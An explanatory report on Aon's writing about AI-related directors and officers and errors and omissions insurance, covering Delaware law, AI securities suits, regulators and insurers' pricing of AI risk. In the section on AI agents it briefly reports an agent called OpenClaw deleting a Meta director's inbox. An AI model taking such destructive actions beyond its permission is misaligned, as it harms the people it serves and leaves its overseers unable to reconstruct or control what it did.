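# Aon on artificial intelligence in directors and officers and professional liability insurance

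## What Aon does, and how the two kinds of liability insurance work

Aon plc is one of the world's largest insurance brokers. A broker advises the buyer of insurance and negotiates price and terms with insurers, who pay the claims. Since 2024 Aon has published notes, guides and testimony on artificial intelligence as a source of lawsuits, and much of it concerns two kinds of cover. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays defence costs, settlements and judgments when someone sues a company's leaders, and often the company itself, over how they ran it or what they told investors. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance protects a firm when its faulty service or product causes a client financial loss. Insurers also sell it as professional liability or, in Britain, professional indemnity insurance.

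Aon has its head office in Dublin, and its shares trade in New York. Its revenue for 2025 was $17.2 billion. About half, $8.5 billion, came from Commercial Risk Solutions, the business that arranges insurance for companies, and another $2.8 billion came from reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Most of the rest came from health and wealth services. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $9.3 billion, with close to half again from commercial risk, according to Aon's *Form 10-Q* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Aon completed its largest recent purchase, the American broker USI, which has annual revenue of about $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Aon Completes $17 Billion USI Deal to Expand U.S. Middle-Market Reach* (2026).

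### How a broker earns its money

Brokers usually earn a commission. The *Compensation guide for US clients* from Aon's rival Marsh explains that the insurer pays the broker a percentage of the premium, at a rate that varies with the type of insurance and the insurer. Some clients negotiate a fee instead, or pay one on top of the commission. Aon's *Client Engagement and Compensation Guide* is less specific about how Aon is paid, and says the forms of payment Aon accepts differ from country to country.

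A more contentious form is the contingent commission, which rewards a broker for the volume of business it places with an insurer and so gives it a reason to favour that insurer. Aon, Marsh and Willis gave up these payments in a settlement after Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, investigated bid-rigging in the industry. State regulators let the big brokers resume in early 2010. Treasury & Risk's *Aon Flips on Contingent Commissions* (2010) reports that Aon said in March that it would not, then changed its mind in July. Aon said this was partly because it wanted to compete on a level playing field, according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Will Begin Accepting Contingent Commissions Again* (2010). This history explains why buyers ask what Aon earns on AI-related policies, though it doesn't show what Aon earns on them today.

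Aon also works for insurers. According to its standing disclosure, *Contractual Relationships with Carriers*, insurers pay Aon directly to arrange their reinsurance, provide consulting, handle some of their claims work and, in some cases, underwrite on their behalf. Aon also invests in insurers, and it acknowledges that gains or losses on those investments could depend in part on policies that its own clients bought.

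Aon also offers advisory products. In 2024 it launched the D&O Risk Analyzer, a data tool that clients use with Aon's brokers, and it offers a similar tool for cyber risk. In July 2026 it added the AI Risk Diagnostic, which assesses how well a company governs its AI. Rosanes (2026) covered the diagnostic for the trade press in *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching*.

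Aon has a commercial interest in its clients seeing AI as a risk to insure, because it earns more when they buy more cover and want more advice about it. That interest is stronger in a soft market, when insurers compete and prices fall, because at an unchanged commission rate a 5% fall in premium cuts commission by 5%. Commercial insurance prices fell 5% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rosanes (2026), in *Commercial rates fell 5% in Q3. Broker growth matched it. Not evenly*, attributed brokers' growth to new business and demand from data centres rather than pricing.

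This interest has a limit, though, because a broker can't arrange cover for a risk that insurers refuse to take. Aon does best if AI risk looks both serious and insurable, which is roughly how its publications present it. Because Aon acts for buyers, it also has good reason to warn them when an insurer narrows a policy.

### D&O insurance and its three parts

Directors sit on the board. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do. Officers are the senior executives, such as the chief executive and the finance chief. A typical D&O policy covers both as "insured persons" and also covers the company for some claims. Depending on the policy's wording, a head of AI whom the board never formally appointed as an officer may not count as an insured person.

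A D&O policy is triggered by a claim, which can be a lawsuit, a written demand for money or, depending on the policy's terms, a regulator's proceeding. The claim must allege a wrongful act by someone acting as a director or officer, or by the company where the policy covers it. D&O policies are nearly always "claims-made", so the policy in force when the claim arrives applies, whatever year the conduct happened. If executives exaggerated an AI product in 2024 and investors sue in 2026, the 2026 policy applies, including any exclusions the insurer had added by then.

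A standard policy for a listed company has three insuring clauses, which the trade calls sides.

- Side A pays on behalf of individual directors and officers when the company cannot pay for them, usually because it is insolvent, or when the law forbids it to.
- Side B repays the company when it has covered its leaders' costs itself, which lawyers call indemnifying them.
- Side C pays for the company's own liability. For a listed company that normally means securities claims only, such as a securities class action, in which investors say that misleading statements or omissions distorted the share price and cost them money.

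Sides B and C normally carry a retention, the amount of a loss that the company bears before the insurer pays anything. Side A usually has none, which is why Aon calls it "first-dollar coverage". All three commonly share one limit, the most the insurer will pay for the policy period, and defence costs normally count against it.

### A worked example

Larch Software and all the figures that follow are invented. The company is a listed Delaware corporation with a D&O limit of $50 million, shared across the three sides. Its retention is $5 million under Sides B and C and zero under Side A. The example excludes defence costs for now.

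Investors sue Larch and its chief executive, alleging that they overstated what the company's AI could do, and the parties settle for $20 million. Larch pays the first $5 million. The insurer pays the other $15 million under Side C, which covers the company's own share, and Side B, which covers anything Larch pays on the chief executive's behalf.

Later a shareholder brings a derivative suit, a suit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. The shareholder alleges that the directors harmed Larch by failing to supervise the AI business. That case also settles for $20 million, but this time the money is owed to Larch. The insurer pays all of it under Side A.

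| | Investor settlement | Derivative settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Investors | Larch itself |
| Larch pays | $5 million | Nothing |
| Insurer pays | $15 million (Sides B and C) | $20 million (Side A) |
| Directors and officers pay | Nothing | Nothing |
| Limit remaining afterwards | $35 million | $15 million |

Larch could pay the first settlement for its directors but can't pay the second because of section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs a large share of America's listed companies. Subsection (a) covers suits by outsiders. It allows a corporation to pay a director's expenses, judgments, fines and "amounts paid in settlement", provided that the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct to be in, or not opposed to, the company's best interests. Subsection (b) covers suits "by or in the right of the corporation", which include derivative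 suits. It allows the corporation to pay expenses, including lawyers' fees, but not judgments or settlements. If a court has found the director liable to the company, even the expenses need a court's approval. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*, a teaching text, likewise states that a corporation has no power to indemnify its people for judgments in a derivative suit.

The reason is that the payment would be circular. If Larch gave its directors $20 million so that they could pay Larch $20 million, the company would recover nothing from the suit.

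The rule is general, not absolute. Under subsection (f), the rights in section 145 do not exclude others that a bylaw or agreement may give, which leaves room for legal dispute. Subsection (g) matters more in practice. It allows a corporation to buy insurance for its directors "whether or not the corporation would have the power to indemnify" them. This is the legal basis for Side A, which works because the money comes from outside the company. The Delaware Code now extends the permission to captives, which are insurers that a company owns itself, even though the money is then arguably the company's own. The conditions include that the captive's terms must exclude deliberate fraud that a court has finally established, and that shareholders must be told of a proposed payment when they get notice of a derivative settlement.

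Larch's directors lost no money because the limit was large. With a limit of $25 million, the investor settlement would use $15 million, leaving only $10 million for the derivative settlement. The directors would have to pay the other $10 million themselves or settle for less. Defence costs would leave even less for settlements, because every dollar the insurer spends on lawyers normally reduces the shared limit. That includes the directors' legal bills in the derivative suit if Larch pays them and claims them back under Side B above the retention. Many companies therefore buy extra Side A cover that the company's own claims cannot exhaust.

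Aon's guide for directors, *Navigating AI-Related Risks*, calls Side A cover "critical" and warns that without it leaders may have to pay derivative settlements themselves. This is accurate under Delaware law. The same was already true of derivative suits over bribery or unsafe products, so AI strengthens the case for Side A only if it leads to more such suits or bigger ones. A listed company with an ordinary three-part policy already has some Side A cover, so its board has to decide how much it needs and on what wording.

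### E&O insurance

E&O insurance covers a firm that sells a service or a technology product, such as a consultancy, an accountancy practice or a software house, together with its staff. As with D&O insurance, the claim must be made during the policy period, but the claimant is typically a client who alleges that the firm's negligent act, error or omission caused a financial loss. Policies for technology companies usually also cover a product's failure to perform as promised. Above the retention, the insurer pays the firm's defence costs and the damages or settlement. The policy has no equivalent of Sides A, B and C, because claims mainly target the firm and seldom put its directors' personal wealth at risk.

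The quickest way to tell the two covers apart is to look at who is claiming. D&O claims come from investors, regulators and shareholders acting for the company, typically over a fall in the share price or damage to the company from bad management. E&O claims come from customers, typically over money they lost by relying on the firm's work. Bodily injury and property damage mostly fall under a third kind of policy, general or product liability.

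One failure can lead to claims under both kinds of policy. Suppose a payroll company's AI system miscalculates the wages of thousands of its clients' employees. The clients sue for the cost of correcting the errors, which is an E&O claim. If the payroll company had told investors that the system was nearly error-free, and its shares fall when the errors become known, the investors have a D&O claim as well. The company then has to deal with two policies and two retentions. If the policies are with different insurers, each insurer has a reason to argue that the other should cover part of the loss.

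AI strains E&O insurance because insurers price cover from past losses and have few AI losses to go on. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets such as data and intellectual property, told a US Senate subcommittee that insurers lack enough loss history to underwrite E&O with confidence for exposures including "hallucinations", false outputs that an AI system presents as fact (Kalinich, 2025, *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*). He also said that some insurers had begun to write AI exclusions into their policies.

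### What Aon has published on AI

Several Aon units have written about AI and liability insurance. The earliest and most legally focused work comes from the Financial Services Group which, despite its name, deals with insurance for executives and employers. Aon's *FSG Content Center* lists D&O, employment practices, fiduciary liability, crime, and kidnap and ransom among the group's topics. In April 2024 the group released Aon's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a short note on D&O risk that lists two of its D&O specialists, Nicholas Reider and Morgan Bui, as contacts. The note describes the theories of liability that recur in almost everything Aon has written since: investor suits over false statements about AI, regulatory action, and derivative suits over poor oversight.

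The guide for directors seems to have come out later in 2024, judging by the laws and earnings calls it cites. It reuses passages from the April note, adds a section on regulation in Europe and Colorado, and quotes Reider and two colleagues from Aon's workforce consulting business. The Financial Services Group also covered AI in its review of 2024, which *Aon's Year in Review Highlights Securities Litigation Trends and AI-Related Risks* summarised for the captive insurance trade.

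Aon also publishes shorter pieces in its *Quick Insights* series. One introduced a legal review of the fourth quarter of 2024, which included work on AI by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. A 2025 piece by Adam Furmansky discussed three investor suits, two of them filed that June. An unsigned piece from 2026 argued that AI claims were "no longer theoretical".

The most political of these texts is Kalinich's testimony on 30 July 2025 to the Senate banking committee's subcommittee on securities, insurance and investment. He asked for a national, principles-based framework for AI and for state measures to encourage AI-specific insurance, which would widen Aon's market. Aon's article *AI Risk 2026* is the broadest, covering D&O and E&O alongside cyber, employment and intellectual property risks. It quotes Brent Rieth, head of Global Cyber Solutions, and Adam Peckman,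 who leads Aon's cyber risk consulting practice worldwide. In November 2026 Aon warned that AI failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses for insurers themselves (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Insurers worried about such losses are potential customers for reinsurance, which Aon also arranges.

Aon usually promotes its services when it discusses AI risk. The April 2024 note and the 2026 Quick Insight both close by inviting readers to contact their Aon broker. Furmansky recommends a "comprehensive" D&O policy, *AI Risk 2026* mentions Aon's Cyber Risk Analyzer, and Kalinich mentioned the company's risk analyzers and a new data centre programme in his evidence to the Senate.

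The Financial Services Group's notes carry a disclaimer that Aon "is not a law firm" and gives no legal, financial or tax advice, and that its commentary rests "solely on Aon's experience as insurance practitioners". The directors' guide and *AI Risk 2026* have a shorter disclaimer of legal advice and any guarantee of accuracy. Aon's experience is most useful on what insurers are asking and offering, which a broker sees every day across many clients. Aon has no comparable experience of what courts will decide, and in the notes it refers readers to their own lawyers.

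## Lawsuits against directors and officers over AI

Most of the AI cases Aon describes are securities class actions. Investors bring them under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under that section. They usually add a claim under Section 20(a), which makes the people who control a company liable for its violations.

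### What investors have to prove

Under Rule 10b-5, investors must show four main things.

- The defendants said something false that mattered to investors, or left out a fact that made their statements misleading. Silence alone is not enough.
- They did so deliberately or recklessly. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter.
- Investors relied on the statement. If a share trades in an efficient market, courts presume that its price reflected what the company said, so investors need not have read the press release.
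- The misstatement caused the loss, which normally means that the share price fell when the truth came out.

Defendants often argue that their statements were puffery, the legal term for vague optimism, which doesn't count as a misstatement because no reasonable investor would rely on it. They also argue that their statements were forecasts protected by the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the Act, a company is not liable for a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if investors can't show that the speaker knew it was false.

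The 1995 Act also made it harder to start a case. Before investors can demand internal documents, their complaint must identify each false statement, explain why it was false, and give facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. Defendants challenge the complaint with a motion to dismiss. In January 2026, for example, a Texas judge dismissed a suit against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. He found that investors had adequately alleged falsity for only two statements and scienter for none, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*. AI suits must meet the same requirements, though this case wasn't about AI washing.

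### Tempus AI, step by step

Tempus AI is a Chicago company that sells genetic tests, licenses health data and markets AI for medicine. In June 2025 an investor, Trevor Shouse, sued the company, its chief executive, Eric Lefkofsky, and its finance chief, Jim Rogers. Shouse's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) shows how such a case is argued and where it is weak.

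Shouse mainly challenged the more than $900 million in "total remaining contract value" that Tempus reported in August 2024. He alleged that Tempus had inflated its contract values, partly by counting options that customers were free to decline. But he also quoted Tempus's definition of the measure, which assumes that customers take up every option and never terminate early, so it is hard to argue that Tempus hid the fact that it counted the options.

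He also attacked a joint venture with SoftBank. Each partner put in ¥15 billion, about $96 million, and the venture paid Tempus the same amount to license its data and technology. Shouse said this looked like "round-tripping", in which a company's own money comes back to it as revenue. These amounts also came from Tempus's quarterly report.

To show scienter, Shouse argued that Lefkofsky and Rogers must have known the truth because of their positions and access to internal information. Courts seldom accept that argument on its own. Reliance was easier to show because Tempus trades on Nasdaq, which makes the presumption of reliance available. To show loss, Shouse cited the 19% fall in Tempus shares on 28 May 2025, from $65.87 to $53.20, after Spruce Point, a short-selling investment firm, published a critical report. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, and some courts doubt that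 their analysis of public information reveals anything new.

Tempus could also have used both standard defences. Lefkofsky told analysts that the new contracts were "really good size deals", which is close to puffery, and that he expected most big customers to renew, which is a forecast.

The lead investor dropped the case in November 2025, before a judge had ruled on any of the claims. He said that after a thorough investigation he could not write an amended complaint that met the 1995 Act's standard. Other shareholders may still sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tempus Investor Drops Lawsuit Levying Short Seller Accusations* (2025).

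Aon's account of the case is a little imprecise. Furmansky wrote that Tempus was accused of overstating its AI capabilities, but the case was largely an ordinary dispute about revenue. Shouse accused Tempus of hiding specific facts about contracts, the joint venture and billing at a company it had bought. He also complained that Tempus called itself an AI company while earning little from AI, and Spruce Point did say that Tempus overstated its AI capabilities.

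### Claims about what a company's AI can do

The lawsuit against Innodata, a data engineering company, is a closer fit for AI washing. Innodata's shares fell more than 30% on 15 February 2024 after a research firm criticised it. Six days later a shareholder sued, alleging that its AI software was only "rudimentary", according to Bloomberg Law's *Innodata Investor Sues Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings, Services* (2024). Aon cited the suit within weeks in its first AI note and fairly added that its merits had not yet been tested. In a later guide for directors, Aon used Innodata to demonstrate the risk without that caveat.

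In April 2026 Judge Jamel Semper dismissed the investors' second amended complaint against Innodata, partly because it gave too little detail to show that the former employees it cited would have known what they described, according to MLex's *Innodata gets investor's amended US claims dismissed* (2026). He found that it did not adequately allege falsity, scienter or loss causation, Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reported. The dismissal left the investors free to try again, according to *AI Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes*, an article from BFA Law, a firm that represents investors. By then Innodata had been defending itself for 26 months, and a D&O insurer can face defense costs even when the company wins.

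The claim against Apple looks stronger. In June 2024 Apple announced AI upgrades to Siri, its voice assistant, for that autumn, but in March 2025 it delayed them indefinitely. Investors allege that Apple barely had a working prototype and had shown video mock-ups of technology that didn't exist, according to *Apple, Inc*, a case summary from Kessler Topaz, another investors' law firm. Because this allegation concerns the state of the product when Apple announced it, the protection for forecasts may not apply.

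*Tucker v. Apple*, the case Aon cited, was the first of several. BLB&G's *Apple Inc* links it to a later suit, now led by South Korea's National Pension Service, that also covers Apple's compliance with a court order about its App Store. Apple has moved to dismiss, calling the claim that fraud caused its share price to fall a "massive and unsupported leap", according to Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. The judge had the full written arguments but had not ruled by August 2026. If the case proceeds, investors will have to separate the effect of the Siri delay on the share price from that of the App Store dispute.

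### Harm from another company's AI

A lawsuit by Reddit investors concerns Google's AI rather than Reddit's own. Many people reach the discussion site through Google, which in 2024 began putting AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Tamraz's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) calls the result "zero-click search", in which users read an answer that draws on Reddit and never visit the site. Investors say that Reddit's executives knew this was cutting traffic more severely than earlier changes at Google had, and that they had no reasonable basis for their forecasts of users and advertising revenue. Reddit moved to dismiss in February 2026, and the motion was still pending in September, according to Kessler Topaz's *Reddit, Inc.*. Reddit argues that it was always open about competition from Google, according to Law360's *Tamraz, Jr v. Reddit, Inc.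 et al*.

Furmansky called this type of claim "perhaps the next frontier in AI litigation". The reasoning is sound, since many more companies can lose business to someone else's AI than can exaggerate their own. But the only evidence so far is one undecided case. Investors also have to identify a statement that the missing information made misleading, because a company has no general duty to announce every threat to its business.

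An investor suit against CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance group, fits none of Aon's patterns. Investors accused the company of concealing that its profitability depended largely on its use of AI. In August 2026 a New York federal judge narrowed the case but let it proceed on "actionable half-truths" about the effects of that use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The allegation is almost the reverse of AI washing, and a company that responds to Aon's warnings by saying less about AI may face a similar claim.

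### Forecasts of revenue and spending

Aon's 2026 note also describes two companies, without naming them, whose AI forecasts failed. One is an "artificial intelligence cloud computing company" that investors sued after delays at a data centre developer. The company is CoreWeave, and *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026), a post on the D&O litigation blog The D&O Diary, describes it in almost identical words.

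CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, listed its shares in March 2025. That November it cut its revenue forecast and blamed a developer that was behind schedule. The following month the *Wall Street Journal* reported how severe the delays were. Investors sued in January 2026, alleging that the developer had begun warning of the delays nine months before CoreWeave told the market. If they can prove that executives received those warnings, they will have the kind of evidence of scienter that the Tempus case lacked. The case is at an early stage, and investors applied to lead it in March 2026, according to Kessler Topaz's *CoreWeave, Inc.*

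Aon's wording on the other company, Oracle, is again very close to that of The D&O Diary's *Oracle Hit with Massive AI Infrastructure-Related Securities Suit* (2026). Investors allege that Oracle promised that spending on AI data centres would quickly produce revenue. In December 2025 it reported revenue growth below estimates and negative free cash flow of more than $10 billion, and raised its planned capital spending for the year by $15 billion, to $50 billion. The investors also sought to suggest a motive by alleging that executives had sold $1.87 billion of shares, as InvestmentNews' *Investors sue Oracle, allege executives dumped $1.87B amid AI hype* (2026) reported.

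The D&O Diary described the case as premature and said it read more like a complaint about mismanagement than one about misrepresentation. The second objection is serious because Section 10(b) punishes deception, not poor strategy. The investors filed a longer complaint in July 2026. Written arguments over dismissal run until 18 December, according to Kessler Topaz's *Oracle Corporation*, so a ruling before 2027 is unlikely.

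None of the six cases that Aon has described has produced a reported settlement.

### How many suits there are, and how they end

Two rival economics consultancies, Cornerstone Research (working with Stanford Law School) and NERA, publish the most useful counts of AI-related securities class actions. Their totals differ slightly because each uses its own definition of "AI-related".

| Period | Cornerstone and Stanford | NERA |
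|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 | 16 |
| 2025 | 16 | 17 |
| First half of 2026 | 15 | 18 |

Aon was right to expect growth. The consultancy Cornerstone Research said in July 2026 that AI filings were on pace to nearly double (*Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026*). Half-year figures are an unreliable guide, though. Investors filed 12 AI suits in the first half of 2025 and only four in the second, according to Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*.

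The trade press has reported "over 50" AI suits both as a count for the first half of 2025 and as a total since 2020. PropertyCasualty360 gives the figure for 2020 to mid-2025, and only this longer period is plausible, because NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2025) counts just 13 suits in the first half of 2025.

AI suits involve very large companies. They made up 13% of core filings in the first half of 2026 but nearly three-quarters of alleged investor losses, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). Those losses are the drop in a company's market value when the alleged truth emerged, and they usually far exceed what anyone pays. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who works on the count, attributed the imbalance to "a small number of high-impact matters", according to Bloomberg Law's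 *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), so total losses are a poor measure of a mid-sized company's risk.

A Law360 analysis (2025) of all nine rulings in AI suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025 found that these suits were no more likely than average to survive dismissal, although some lawyers had predicted that they would be. Nine rulings is a small sample, but the later Innodata ruling is consistent with that finding.

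Of the 105 securities class actions of all kinds that ended in the first half of 2026, 40 settled, and courts or plaintiffs disposed of the other 65 (62%) without a settlement. The average settlement was $54 million and the median $18 million, according to NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026). The median is the better guide for most companies because a few very large settlements pull up the average. Too few AI cases have settled to say whether they cost more.

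### Regulators

In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had recently promised "war without quarter" on people who raise money with untruths about AI. Aon quoted the threat in its April 2024 note and again in the guide. In late 2024 Aon said that SEC examiners would check investment advisers' AI disclosures in the coming year, and it advised companies to consider AI-specific improvements to their D&O policies.

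Gensler left the SEC in January 2025. That month the agency settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over its statements about an AI product that takes orders, and in April it sued the founder of the shopping app Nate. Since 2024 the US attorney in Manhattan has also indicted two executives for fraud over their companies' AI capabilities and revenue, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation*. But the broad campaign that Gensler threatened hasn't followed. Lucas (2026), in *D&O's mixed signals*, put overall SEC enforcement at its lowest in a decade.

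At least for the SEC, that counts against the prediction in Aon's 2026 note of "greater regulatory involvement" that would lead to private suits. Private investors have filed more AI suits anyway.

### The duty of oversight

Aon's other main warning is about derivative suits. These usually rest on the duty of oversight, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in *Caremark* in 1996. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. The shareholder must show bad faith, not just a poor system, and must normally also show that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue.

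Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Bad faith is a form of disloyalty, so the charter can't excuse it, which is what Aon means by "non-exculpable" liability.

In January 2023 the same court extended the duty to officers, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. It held that the company's former head of human resources had to report and act on warnings within his area. Aon relies on this ruling, without naming it, to argue that executives who run AI day to day are especially exposed. That reading is reasonable, because a chief technology officer who buried reports that an AI system was discriminating against customers would be in a similar position. Aon does not mention that the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors five weeks later.

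Aon's 2026 note goes further, suggesting that courts may come to treat exaggerated AI claims as "governance failures" by the board. *Operational AI Washing*, a June 2026 Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, reports that no final Delaware decision had yet applied *Caremark* to AI governance. Delaware judges' reluctance to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risk also weakens the theory, since an AI product that sells badly is a business risk. Oversight claims are more likely to succeed when the company broke the law or endangered people.

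Shareholders are nonetheless filing derivative suits over AI, and PropertyCasualty360 reports that these often accompany AI-related securities class actions. In August 2026 a shareholder sued Apple's directors and executives, alleging that they knowingly used copyrighted material to develop its AI, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Accusing them of choosing an unlawful strategy is a more direct charge than poor supervision. Apple is a California corporation and the case is in a California federal court, so it is unlikely to settle the question for Delaware companies.

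New AI laws could strengthen oversight claims by adding rules that companies might break. Aon's guide highlights the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to a system's level of risk, and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Both timetables have shifted since. The EU Act took effect in stages from August 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. Colorado's legislature voted in 2025 to postpone its law from February to June 2026, and planned to revisit it before then. The text and dates of both laws may have changed again, so they are worth checking. The guide also lists Canada's Bill C-27 among regulations that already address AI risks, but the bill never became law and lapsed in January 2025.

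### Aon's case for Side A cover

Besides the Delaware rule on indemnification, Aon cites the size of derivative settlements, which it says have grown over the past decade to millions and "sometimes even hundreds of millions" of dollars. In 2021, for example, Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

The Boeing case involved two crashes and 346 deaths, and the shareholders had evidence that the board had no committee for aircraft safety. No AI case has yet involved comparable facts. The comparison matters more for boards of companies that use AI in medicine, vehicles or lending than for boards of companies that use it to draft marketing copy.

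Side A cover is also more useful for settlements than for judgments, although Aon mentions both. D&O policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it in a final ruling, and a judgment that a director acted in bad faith could trigger that exclusion. A settlement normally avoids such a finding, so directors and shareholders both have a reason to settle while the insurance is still available.

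## Cover for AI errors by technology and service firms, and the wording of policies

Clients, like investors, can sue over AI. A client that loses money by relying on a firm's faulty AI output can usually claim for breach of contract, negligence or both.

In a contract claim, the client has to show that the firm broke a promise and that this caused the loss. If a vendor promised that its software would calculate sales tax correctly, it doesn't matter why the model got the tax wrong. In a negligence claim, the client has to show that the firm took less care than a competent firm would. A false output alone doesn't prove that. The negligence usually lies in what a person did, such as sending the output to the client without checking it.

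### The claims so far

In the best-known ruling, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, to a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a discount. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its own website, according to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a professional firm that blamed its software would face the same objection.

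Deloitte's Australian firm used generative AI on a report for a government department, and the report contained invented references. In October 2025 the firm agreed to refund the last instalment of the contract, which was worth about A$440,000. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* cites a California court's $10,000 penalty against a lawyer over a brief written with ChatGPT. Many errors and omissions policies exclude refunds of fees and court penalties, so insurers may pay nothing in cases like these.

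Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, has sued Google for at least $110 million, the largest sum in the news, over false statements in Google's AI search summaries. The company is claiming defamation and was not relying on Google's advice, so the case is a poor guide to what a client might recover from a consultant. In October, John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" on AI, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

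### AI agents and blurred responsibility

AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. Kalinich told the Senate subcommittee that agents were already booking travel, writing code and executing financial transactions with little human oversight. He asked who is responsible if an agent buys restricted materials or gives bad financial advice: the developer, the company that deployed it, or the person who set its parameters. He said agents collapse "traditional chains of accountability" and that insurers didn't design traditional policies for machines that act independently.

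The answer is often simpler for the client than Kalinich's question implies, because the client can sue the firm it hired, and the firm can't avoid liability by blaming its supplier. It is harder to settle whether the firm or the developer bears the loss afterwards. The firm will say the developer's system was faulty, and the developer will say the firm configured it badly or gave it too much access.

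Contracts between AI developers and the firms that use their products frequently limit the developer's liability, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. If a firm pays a client $3 million and its contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, say $60,000, the firm can recover no more than that from the developer. An E&O insurer that pays the claim normally takes over the firm's right to sue the developer, but the cap still applies.

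The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* describes a further problem with evidence. After an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Aon adds that an agent's behaviour can change without a new software release or any decision by management, so a firm may not know when to check it again.

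People who never hired the vendor may also sue it. Job applicants allege that screening software that Workday sells to employers discriminated against them. A US judge let them argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court certified the case as a nationwide collective action, which allows other applicants to join but doesn't decide whether Workday is liable.

### Why insurers find AI errors hard to price

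To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will occur and how much each will cost. If one firm in 200 has a $2 million claim each year, the average cost is $10,000 per firm. If one in 20 does, it is $100,000. With few past claims, an insurer can't easily tell which estimate is closer.

Kalinich said that insurers had this problem with hallucinations under E&O policies, deepfakes under crime policies, and faults in autonomous robots under general or product liability policies. But where AI resembles an existing danger, such as a cyber attack or discrimination at work, insurers can use data from past losses.

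Some insurers have responded with exclusions or sublimits, which are smaller caps within a policy's main limit. According to Kalinich, some E&O policies now exclude claims over decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithmic systems. He didn't name the insurers or give the full clause. "Solely" is fairly narrow, because a firm can avoid the exclusion by showing that a person made the decision. "Materially" is much wider, and could exclude a claim over an AI-drafted valuation even if an accountant reviewed and signed it.

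### One large loss or thousands at once

Kalinich is more worried that many losses could happen at once. A hypothetical insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim in a given year. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, the insurer will receive about ten a year and very rarely more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and can only suffer the loss together, it will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other.

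Kalinich described the limits of the insurance market, without forecasting an event, in a Financial Times report, *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (23 November 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, he said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. A summary in AI News' *AI is too risky to insure* (2025) gives the number of losses as 10,000.

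*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, an independent study by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), supports the general point. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and with existing lines of cover and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few model providers was the only "genuinely novel" insurability problem among the boundary cases they examined. They found no public product that covers losses from this dependence across many insurers' clients.

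Kalinich also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The study, which the press covered in July 2026, includes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Critics have pointed out that AIUC would gain from demand for specialist cover.

The concern already affects policy wording. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause "widespread" incidents at the same time. A client of a failed model provider could have no cover for even a modest loss because other companies suffered the same failure.

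### Three responses from insurers

Many policies don't mention AI. The insurance industry calls the resulting exposure "silent AI". The term comes from "silent cyber", the cyber losses that insurers found they might owe under ordinary property and liability policies after the 2017 NotPetya attack. The AIUC study estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent.

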